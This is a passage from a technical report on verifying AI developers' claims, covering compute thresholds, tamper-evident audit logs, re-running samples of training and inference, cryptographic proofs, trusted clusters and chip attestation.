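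Regulators are not much better placed. Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate, that developers have disclosed every relevant run, or that nobody has used distillation or distributed training to stay under a threshold. The US reporting rule came from an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and the British system is voluntary and has no compute threshold. Only the EU has a threshold in force. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines, which gives providers a reason to be careful, but it will still largely receive their own records.

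### Whether compute predicts risk

Even an accurate count of training compute would not show how dangerous a model is. The case for using compute as a guide starts with the well-established finding that models with more pretraining compute are better at predicting the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that shows this pattern. But according to their review, compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for safety rules, which are often about a single skill, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

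Several developments have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a model under a fixed threshold today can do more than one under it three years ago. Fine-tuning can add a specific skill with a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, also do better when they use more compute on each answer, and the training total doesn't include that compute. Two models with the same total can therefore perform very differently, depending on how long their operators let them work on a problem.

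Erben and colleagues accept these objections but still defend thresholds. They argue that a regulator needs a measure it can use before a model is released, and preferably before training starts. Compute qualifies because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance, while a benchmark needs a finished model. Outsiders can in principle check compute without seeing the model's design or data. Using more compute also costs more, so the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. Developers have so far tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger models, so the largest training runs still produce models near the frontier. The threshold doesn't have to catch every risky model, because the AI Act also lets the authorities classify a model below it as a systemic risk.

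Some in industry accept compute as an imperfect indicator. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using it "for now", on the grounds that the amount of training data would be a worse indicator. It also asks for an alternative based on capabilities, but concedes that benchmarks go out of date too quickly to provide legal certainty on their own.

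Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. If it should mark a fixed level of capability, regulators have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. If it should pick out the most advanced models of the day, they have to keep raising it, because training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or about tenfold every year and a half. Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year.

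Even the higher threshold would cover many models within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would keep the number of covered models small, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, and the developer with that information may be the least willing to share it.

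A compute threshold works fairly well for deciding which models to examine first. If it flags a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary assessment. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a model from examination, because a developer can stay below the threshold by distilling a larger model, then make the distilled model more capable by using more compute when it runs.

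## Keeping records an outsider can rely on

Almost every number in a compute estimate comes from the developer's own records, and so does most of the evidence about safety tests. An *audit trail* is a record of development steps and decisions that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues pointed to the flight data recorders on airliners as a precedent. AI developers could already log code changes, training runs and model outputs, but unlike nuclear power and many other industries, they had no standard for which logs to keep.

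### What the trail should contain

| Event | Entry | What an outsider needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Code version, with libraries and compiler settings | To run the same program again |
| | Data manifest: every file with its hash, and the order of use | To see what the model learned from, and to count tokens |
| | Settings, such as batch size, number format and random seeds | To repeat steps and recalculate the compute |
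| | Chip allocation: which chips worked on the run, and when | To add up the chip-hours |
| | Hash and time of each checkpoint | To tie the finished model to this run |
| Safety test | Hash of the model tested | To compare it with the model in service |
| | Prompts, tools and number of attempts per task | To judge how hard the testers tried |
| | Full transcripts | To mark the answers again |
| | Excluded runs, each with a reason | To see whether the company dropped bad results |
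| Release decision | Names and roles of the people who decided | To know whom to question |
| | Hashes of the reports they had in front of them | To see whether they had the final test results |
| | Dissent, in the dissenters' own words | To learn which risks colleagues raised |

Software engineers already have a format for part of the training record in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for documenting how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the builder and gives the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the components. That list does not include chip allocation or who approved a release.

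A record that looks complete can still lack a detail an outsider needs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 popular repositories of *quantized* models, compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. None recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to make the files. The researchers repeated the quantization for four of the repositories using what the publishers had disclosed, and could not reproduce any file in a common 4-bit format. When they added a compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, seven of eight files matched the published ones bit for bit.

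Quantization also complicates the comparison between the tested model and the released one. If a developer tests the full-precision weights but serves a quantized copy, the hashes differ even though nobody cheated. The trail therefore needs an entry for every conversion, with the hashes of the files before and after.

Code versions are easier to verify, because Git, the usual tool for tracking them, identifies each saved change (a "commit") by a hash. The hash shows what the code was but not who wrote it. Anyone can type any name as the author, so checking authorship also requires a digital signature. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of the roughly 5.9 billion commits in a collection of code. AI companies may sign a larger share of their internal commits.

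Test runs excluded from the results are the easiest entries to leave out of the record. A software fault is a good reason to stop a test and repeat it, but a team that dislikes its score can also claim a fault. If the test software opens an entry before it sends the first prompt, an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result, which somebody then has to explain.

### Making later changes visible

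A developer can protect the log with a *hash chain*. For each new record, a program hashes the record, joins the result to the latest hash in the chain, and hashes the two together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, H(record n))

Suppose the log has 1,000 records and someone changes a test score in record 500. This changes h₅₀₀, which changes h₅₀₁, and so on up to h₁₀₀₀. Anyone who has the original h₁₀₀₀ can recompute the chain and see that the final value no longer matches.

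The person who changed the score can also recompute the chain in a fraction of a second. If the developer holds the only copy of h₁₀₀₀, it can replace that as well, and the forged log will be consistent. An outsider therefore has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the developer sends one to an auditor every evening, it can still rewrite that day's records undetected, but not older ones.

The auditor's copy also helps date the records. In the invented claim, Example Labs set its failure threshold on 1 February. If the auditor received a hash covering the record of that decision the same day, the company can't have written the record after seeing the March results. The auditor should still check that the log contains no second entry with a different threshold. If several outsiders receive hashes, they should compare them, because a developer could keep two logs and show them to different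 outsiders.

A chain is clumsy for proving that a single record belongs to the log, since the developer has to supply a hash for every later record. In a log of a million records, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. A Merkle tree needs far less. With eight records it works like this:

1. The program hashes each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
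3. It repeats this to get two hashes, and then one, the root. The outsider keeps a copy of the root.
4. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the developer hands over the record and three hashes: the one for record 4, the joint one for records 1 and 2, and the joint one for records 5 to 8.
5. The outsider hashes record 3, combines the result with the hash for record 4, then with the one for records 1 and 2, then with the one for records 5 to 8. If this gives the root, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it.

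Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A log of about a million (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A billion records need 30 hashes. The developer can use a similarly short proof to show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added only at the end.

### False and missing entries

A Merkle tree cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. A verifier can test some entries by re-running the logged steps. An unlogged event is harder to find because there is nothing to re-run. The verifier has to compare the log with something outside it. For compute, the best comparison is with the total chip-hours available.

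Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours they can supply 7.2 million chip-hours, and the log accounts for them as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 4,100,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,500,000 |
| Research experiments | 600,000 |
| Safety tests | 100,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 400,000 |
| **Total in the log** | **6,700,000** |
| **Available** | **7,200,000** |
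| **Unexplained** | **500,000** |

If the chips are H100s running at 40% utilisation, the unexplained hours amount to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on almost 12 trillion tokens. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a team that forgot to log its experiments, but the company now has to give one. If the same gap appeared every month, the unexplained compute would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 months.

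A careful cheat would avoid leaving a gap by adding the missing hours to "idle" or "serving customers". The verifier then needs other evidence about those categories, such as power use, which is low for idle chips, and billing records for paying customers. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the expected total with sensors such as power meters, which would make it less dependent on the developer's word. The calculation also assumes that the company has declared all its chips. A company that has 12,000 chips but declares 10,000 could pass this check by accounting for every hour on those 10,000.

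Real logs will never add up exactly, so both sides have to agree on a tolerance. In this example, a tolerance of 2% would let 144,000 chip-hours a month go unexplained, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year. A safety test that takes 500 chip-hours uses 0.007% of the month's supply, so omitting it would fall well within the tolerance. Reconciliation can therefore expose a large hidden training run but not a hidden bad result.

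### Tools for signing and provenance

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouches for it. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give its score on a benchmark. A signed claim can still be false. CoSAI responds that users can then trust the signer less, but this only works if somebody discovers the falsehood.

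Developers can already sign models with free software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and a specification for the signature format two months later. The signature covers a list of all the model's files with their hashes (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. These signatures support claims that a model's files haven't been altered, but fields for training data sources and hardware were still planned when the specification came out.

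The tool's recommended method relies on Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The training program obtains a certificate that identifies the developer or the program and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a *transparency log*, and the model comes with a proof that they are in the log. A company that watches the log can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name. Customers of a closed model can't check any of this themselves, because they never receive the weights.

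CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. A second signature at publication is still useful. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes starting even earlier, by entering hashes of the training data in an append-only log before training begins, so that the developer could not change the list of data afterwards.

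Hashing takes little computation compared with training, but it takes noticeable time on large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary CPU check of a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved hashing to the GPU so that users could check a model every time they load it. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, hashing on a CPU took up to 26 seconds. With Merkle trees, the GPU was up to 269 times faster for SHA3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly, but at most 30 times faster for the widely used SHA-256. Signing took about 9 milliseconds. Storing a separate hash for each layer added 0.11% to the size of one model, while storing one for each training example added 5 to 6.5% to the size of the data sets.

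Recording a whole development process adds more overhead. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel that hashes everything entering and leaving each step and signs a record of the step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data. In preliminary tests that fine-tuned small models, the prototype added less than 8% to training. For Llama 3.1 405B, 8% would be about 2.5 million chip-hours. The overhead would probably be a smaller share at that scale, because most of it came from writing the records and not from the training arithmetic.

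Atlas runs the work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can also provide evidence of what code is running there. This makes false entries harder to write, but Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for GPUs, which do most of the training, was still limited. They also expect the log to expose inputs that a developer leaves out, but it could do so only for work that passes through the monitored system, so a developer could avoid detection by preparing the data on another machine.

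### Keeping and opening the records

A hash is of little use if the file it was computed from is gone. Keeping files can be expensive. At 16 bits per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, and a thousand take up 810 terabytes. The developer and verifier should therefore agree in advance which checkpoints to keep. They should also agree that a missing file counts as a failed check, because otherwise a developer with a false record could escape the check by claiming that a disk had failed.

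Records should last at least as long as the claims that depend on them. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge covered four years, so anyone checking it in July 2027 would need allocation records going back to the pledge's first quarter. Developers should probably keep test transcripts even after they retire a model, since people may discover harm late.

Transcripts and training data can contain personal information, which a developer may have to delete sooner than other records. If the developer deletes a record's contents but keeps its hash, outsiders can still verify the rest of the log, though not the deleted part. Very short records need extra protection. If an entry contains only "approved" or "rejected", an outsider can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this.

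Data manifests, code and settings are also trade secrets, and transcripts of dangerous-capability tests may contain instructions for causing harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still recommends giving auditors access to training processes, compute allocation and governance records, under controlled conditions. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report, while the public would get a redacted version.

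Auditors should be able to choose which records to open. If the developer chooses, it can show them many accurate records and withhold a false one. One solution is to give auditors an index to choose from, with the date and type of every entry. Records of dissent may need narrower access than the rest, because employees may write down fewer of their concerns if they expect many readers.

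## Re-running samples of training and use

A log can be complete, hashed and consistent with the chip-hours, yet describe a training run that never happened. The most direct way to check is *re-execution*, in which the verifier repeats some of the declared work and compares the result with the record. This works well for training because each step depends only on the state saved before it, the batch of data and the settings. A verifier who has all of these can start at any checkpoint without repeating the earlier steps.

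### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol. They had ownership disputes in mind. Someone who steals a finished model has the final weights but not their history, so whoever can produce a history that holds up is probably the owner. The protocol works like this:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records the settings and which examples went into each step, with hashes of those examples.
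2. The prover encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks that the first checkpoint looks like freshly drawn random weights. If training started from an older model, the prover has to supply a proof for that model too.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch it picks the few segments with the largest movement.
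5. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the k steps, and accepts the segment if its own result W′ is close enough to the recorded W:

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The verifier picks the largest updates rather than random ones because honest updates tend to be small, and a forger who takes shortcuts probably needs some large ones.

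Jia and colleagues tested how closely a training run can be repeated, using two small image classifiers. They expressed each error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step of the smaller classifier's training, the error was about 0.001. When they repeated all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, it was 0.955, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. A verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from a recorded checkpoint, even if it has enough compute to repeat the whole run. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch kept the errors well below 1, so a verifier can set a tolerance between the largest error expected from an honest repeat and the distance between unrelated models.

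How much work the verifier does depends on how often the prover saves checkpoints. If the prover saves ten per epoch, a verifier who repeats one segment per epoch does 10% of the original work, but with only one checkpoint per epoch, the verifier has to repeat everything. Keeping that work small therefore takes a lot of storage, especially for large models. A checkpoint used to resume training must include the state of the optimizer, the program that calculates the updates. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two extra numbers for every weight.

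The verifier also sees much of the training data. If it checks a fraction c of each epoch and training lasts E epochs, it can expect to see a fraction 1 − (1 − c)^E of the examples. Checking 10% of each epoch would expose practically all the examples over the classifiers' 200 epochs, but only 10% of them for a language model trained for one epoch.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time, but it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because 100.8 rounds up. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter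 model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different outputs.

Software can remove some of this noise. When Jia and colleagues switched on their training library's deterministic mode, the error over a whole run fell to 0.569 for the smaller classifier but did not improve for the larger one. The mode also required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. For inference, newer software can give identical results every time, as long as the model, program and type of chip stay the same. The verifier can then check for an exact match. Many companies use several kinds of chip, though, so verifiers will often need to allow a tolerance.

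A tolerance gives a dishonest prover some room to cheat. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the distance reduces a whole set of weights to one number, so more than one checkpoint may pass. A cheater needs a false history whose errors are small enough to look like rounding. By 2022 researchers had defeated the early protocols, and one paper was titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a cheater could produce false proofs with little computation, and a proper fix depends on a better understanding of how training works.

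Later work disputes the seriousness of a related threat called *data forging*, in which a developer claims that a model was trained on a different data set than the one it used, for instance one without copyrighted or private material. The researchers who proposed the technique argued that its errors were indistinguishable from hardware noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured that noise for several types of network and found that the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who set the tolerance based on the measured noise would catch such forgeries. Another group had argued for no tolerance at all, on the grounds that floating-point arithmetic is deterministic. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is realistic only when the verifier has the original hardware and software.

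Their result covers the forgeries that existed in 2024, and somebody may find better ones. It shows that the choice of δ matters a great deal. Jia and colleagues had suggested setting δ to the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb. A tolerance based on measured noise leaves less room for forgery.

### Starting from the chips

In proof-of-learning, the verifier examines a model that the prover chooses to show. Yonadav Shavit's design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* starts from the hardware, so the prover must also explain models it would rather not disclose.

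Each AI chip's built-in software copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. Each snapshot contains only a piece of a large model, because the model is spread over many chips. The prover stores the snapshot, and the chip keeps a hash of it. When an inspector later finds the hash, the prover has to produce the matching snapshot and a *training transcript*: the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints of a run that leads to those weights. The verifier then re-runs training steps from the transcript to check it. If the prover can't supply a transcript that passes, the verifier treats that as a sign of a violation.

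The design also tracks chips from the factory to their owners, which gives the verifier a list to draw from. Shavit calculated how many chips the verifier would have to inspect for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days, assuming one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. For an owner of 100,000 chips, catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, would take 771 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would take roughly 24,300, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips.

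This requires a more robust transcript than an ownership dispute does. A thief doesn't know how the model was trained, and gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training. A developer hiding a violation knows the true history and may be willing to pay twice the price of the run for a convincing false one. Shavit left open how to make a transcript that can withstand such a developer. He did see one advantage for the verifier, which is that the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing which tests it will face. The verifier can therefore keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

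### Tests for every segment

Checking a whole transcript by retraining takes too much compute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore develops tests that need less compute, which a verifier can run on every segment, and reserves retraining for the suspicious ones.

Their protocol prevents the prover from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. Before training, the prover hashes every example, then hashes all those hashes together with a random number of its choice. The result is the seed for a public random-number generator, which produces both the starting weights and the data order. If the prover changes one character in one document, it gets a different seed and an unrelated order. It can't tailor the data to the weights, because it must fix the data before it knows the weights. It also can't substitute a cleaner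 data set afterwards, because the checkpoints would not fit the order that the new data set requires.

To tell whether a checkpoint fits an order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. *Loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text. For each example they calculate

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

This number jumps right after the segment that contains the example, then fades. The verifier takes about 1% of the examples from a declared segment and counts those for which the number jumped by more than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order is false, about half will exceed the median, and the chance that 65 or more in a sample of 100 will do so is only about 0.2%.

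A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover could have skipped. By definition, a tenth of unseen examples have jumps below the 10th percentile for unseen examples. If only 4% of the examples in a declared segment fall below that value, the prover can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, but it is a reason to retrain that segment.

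The verifier also looks for sudden changes in the loss on unseen examples and in the distance between checkpoints. It retrains the segments that look odd, plus a few chosen at random in case the prover cheated everywhere and nothing stands out.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

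| False record | What the tests showed |
|---|---|
| Parts of two runs presented as one | The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | The usual memory pattern is missing, which 1% of the data is enough to reveal |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The memorization test finds nothing, but the weights move unusually far and retraining gives a different result |
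| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment skipped | The test for missing data separates even the 5% case from an honest segment |

In the third row, the extra data was either 50% more text of the same kind or an added 5% of computer code. The memorization test misses both because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about.

The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 400,000 chip-hours. If training is divided into 18 segments, each segment retrained adds another 5.6% of the original compute.

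Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal without mathematical guarantees. An attacker who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection, so the protocol can't support a claim such as "we did not train on this book", or show that nobody has planted a hidden trigger in the model. Scale is another uncertainty, because the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a six-millionth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. In published checkpoints of models with 70 million to a billion parameters, the memory effect was clearer in larger models, but it weakened towards the end of training in the smallest one. A developer could keep such a transcript today at little cost, but researchers don't yet know how much a verifier could conclude from it about a frontier model.

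### Replaying a model's answers

Verifying a training run doesn't establish which model customers are using. A provider could save money by serving a compressed copy, or release a different model from the one that passed the safety tests. Providers can also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a comparison of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72% of the time.

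The verifier can check by replaying answers. At each position in a text, a model gives every possible next token a score. The program usually adds some random noise to the scores, so that answers vary, and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest (scoreᵢ + T × noiseᵢ)

T is the *temperature*, which sets how much the noise counts. The noise comes from a random-number generator, so a verifier who knows its seed can reproduce it exactly. Any remaining differences come from rounding errors in the scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then matched. Where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

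The verifier measures the size of each mismatch rather than just counting mismatches. Suppose the verifier's own choice has a total of 12.31. If the provider's token has 12.30, rounding can easily explain the difference. If it has 9, something other than rounding caused the gap. Averaging these gaps over many tokens gives a score for the provider. The verifier can feed in the finished text and get the scores for every position in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again token by token.

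Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, allowing a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. By replaying 300 tokens, they could detect almost without error that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory for the conversation took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. At three dollars per million tokens, a check of 10,000 tokens costs three cents. A provider who substitutes the model for only a few customers is harder to catch, because a random sample is less likely to include those customers.

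Detection was worse when the honest baseline included different types of chip. For the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the standard score could then no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 when the provider had declared 1.0. One honest installation with different software also deviated about as much as the version with compressed working memory. Both sides therefore have to agree beforehand which variations still count as running the same model.

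Comparing the model's internal values is more sensitive. In TOPLOC, an earlier scheme, the provider sends the 128 largest values from the last layer along with the answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested a variant that uses random combinations of the internal values. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods. Neither scheme requires a shared seed, but both show only that the declared model would produce these internal values when given this text. The provider could have generated the text some other way and then run it through the model.

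Replay can also limit the theft of model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an attacker who smuggles weights out of a data centre by hiding them in the model's answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a freely chosen token can carry up to 17 bits. At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B fit into 380 billion tokens. If the verifier replays everything and lets at most 2% of tokens deviate, the attacker needs about 19 trillion tokens.

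All these methods require the weights. Anyone can use them today on open models, and Karvonen and colleagues have published software for this. A customer doesn't need the seed if they set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest provider might behave well only for such requests. For closed models, the developer can check its own service, but outsiders need another arrangement.

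### Testing a public interface

Statistical tests can work without seeds or internal values. One kind uses only text, comparing answers from the public service with answers from a trusted copy of the model to check whether both sets could come from the same source. An evaluator who kept a large set of answers from a pre-release safety test could in principle compare them with answers from the launched product. A difference would show that something had changed, though perhaps only a setting or a hidden instruction.

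Another test has a reference model rank the service's answer among its own answers to the same prompt. This typically requires generating 100 reference answers per prompt, whereas replay needs a single pass. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues report that the ranking test could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original. Replay detected the difference within a few thousand tokens.

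Statistical tests are also easier to fool, because many different texts have the same statistics. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted one setting of a compressed model, a simple statistical test became almost as unreliable as guessing, while replay still worked. Tests from outside are useful for finding careless providers and unannounced changes, but they are weak evidence against a provider who expects them.

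### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. A developer could commit to its weights, keep them secret, and prove that they produced a given answer. Nobody would have to repeat the computation, and the developer could not exploit the tolerance for small differences between original and repeated results.

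The obstacle is speed. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system, ZKTorch, took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads two terabytes per second from memory can go through them in 7 milliseconds, which is roughly the time it needs to generate a token. Proving the token is therefore several hundred thousand times slower than generating it.

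The other system, zkLLM, handled the largest model in the comparison, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It needed 986 seconds for the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. By one extrapolation, a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. This may be too pessimistic, because it assumes a new commitment and proof for every token. As in replay, one pass over the finished text could cover all the tokens. Even so, these timings are for a model about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

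At 2,646 seconds per token, proving just the forward passes for a trillion training tokens would take 84 million years. Processing tokens in batches on many machines would reduce this enormously, but it would still take a long time. Choi and colleagues turned to statistical tests because they considered cryptographic methods impractically slow. Proving only a random sample of steps also reduces the work, but brings back the risk of missing a false step. Proofs may become practical sooner for small computations, such as calculating a model's score on a short safety test.

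### A cluster that both sides trust

Whoever re-runs the work needs the weights, the data and the code, and few developers would give these to a regulator, let alone to a rival government. Shavit proposes solving this with a small *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world.

The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. When a check is due, the prover brings the actual files into the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the hashes. The program then retrains the chosen segments and runs any other agreed tests, such as measuring the finished model's performance on a benchmark. The verifier learns whether the checks succeeded but never sees the weights. The same cluster could replay samples of customer traffic that the verifier chooses.

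The verifier's cluster would not have to be very large. Applying the tests by Choi and colleagues to Llama 3.1 405B and retraining 1% of the run would together take about 700,000 chip-hours, or a month on 1,000 H100s. However, Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and a smaller cluster would probably add up the numbers in a different order, so the verifier might have to allow for larger differences in the results. If the prover uses chips of its own design, the cluster also needs some of those, and the verifier has to be confident that they contain no hidden functions.

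Choi and colleagues suggest a way for the verifier to use less hardware. The verifier picks a segment, and the prover retrains it on its own machines with more frequent checkpoints. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments, and the process repeats until a segment is short enough for the verifier to check on its own.

Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that still have to be built. They also list a harder problem. The prover supplies the code and data that the cluster runs, and someone has to detect whether the prover designed them to make a false record pass. Chips that attest to the code they run could make much of the re-running unnecessary, but only for verifiers who trust the chips.

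### Reinforcement learning

The protocol by Choi and colleagues relies on the prover fixing all the data before training starts. This is impossible in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data as it trains. Choi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no solution, as did Shavit. The gap matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning to train their reasoning models.

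Existing methods might cover parts of it. Choi and colleagues describe a version of their protocol for data that arrive in large batches, in which the prover calculates a new seed from each batch before training on it. A developer could do the same after each round of attempts. This would fix the order of the attempts but would not show that the model produced them, since the developer might have written some itself or copied them from a stronger model. To check this, the verifier could re-run a sample of attempts on the checkpoint that supposedly generated them, as Karvonen and colleagues do with ordinary answers.

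The record would need to be very detailed. Training systems often generate attempts with weights that are a few steps old, so the record would have to identify the exact checkpoint that produced each attempt. The verifier also has to run the program that scored the attempts. If the model searched the web or used other tools, the developer must have saved the responses, because the same search may return different results a week later.

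Karvonen and colleagues tested replay on chat prompts, not on reinforcement learning, so their 2025 results supply at most one component of a method for verifying such training. Baker and colleagues, also in 2025, listed false records that pass partial re-execution as an open problem for all kinds of training. Verifiers in 2026 should therefore not assume that re-execution can establish which data a reasoning model learned from. Repeating a few updates can show that training on the recorded attempts leads from one checkpoint to the next, but the developer may have invented those attempts.

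## Evidence from the chip itself

It would be much harder for a developer to invent training records if the chips that did the work had signed them. Some AI chips can already use a key that their owner cannot read to sign a simpler statement, which identifies the software they are running. This is called *attestation*.

### From power-on to signed report

NVIDIA's H100 can attest to its software, but NVIDIA has published only an outline of how it does so. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, driver code and messages they intercepted on a working machine. It runs roughly like this:

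1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different key, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip powers up, it starts with a program that nobody can alter because it is part of the hardware. This program checks the signature on the next piece of *firmware*, the chip's built-in software, before starting it. Each piece then checks the one after it. This is *secure boot*.
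3. The chip *measures* its firmware and settings, which means that it hashes them. It combines some of the hashes with the fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
4. The verifier asks for a report, normally with a fresh random number so that the chip's owner can't reuse an old one. The chip fills the report with 64 measurement records and signs it with the attestation key.
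5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has withdrawn any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for that version of the firmware and driver. If any measurement differs, the chip is not in the expected state.

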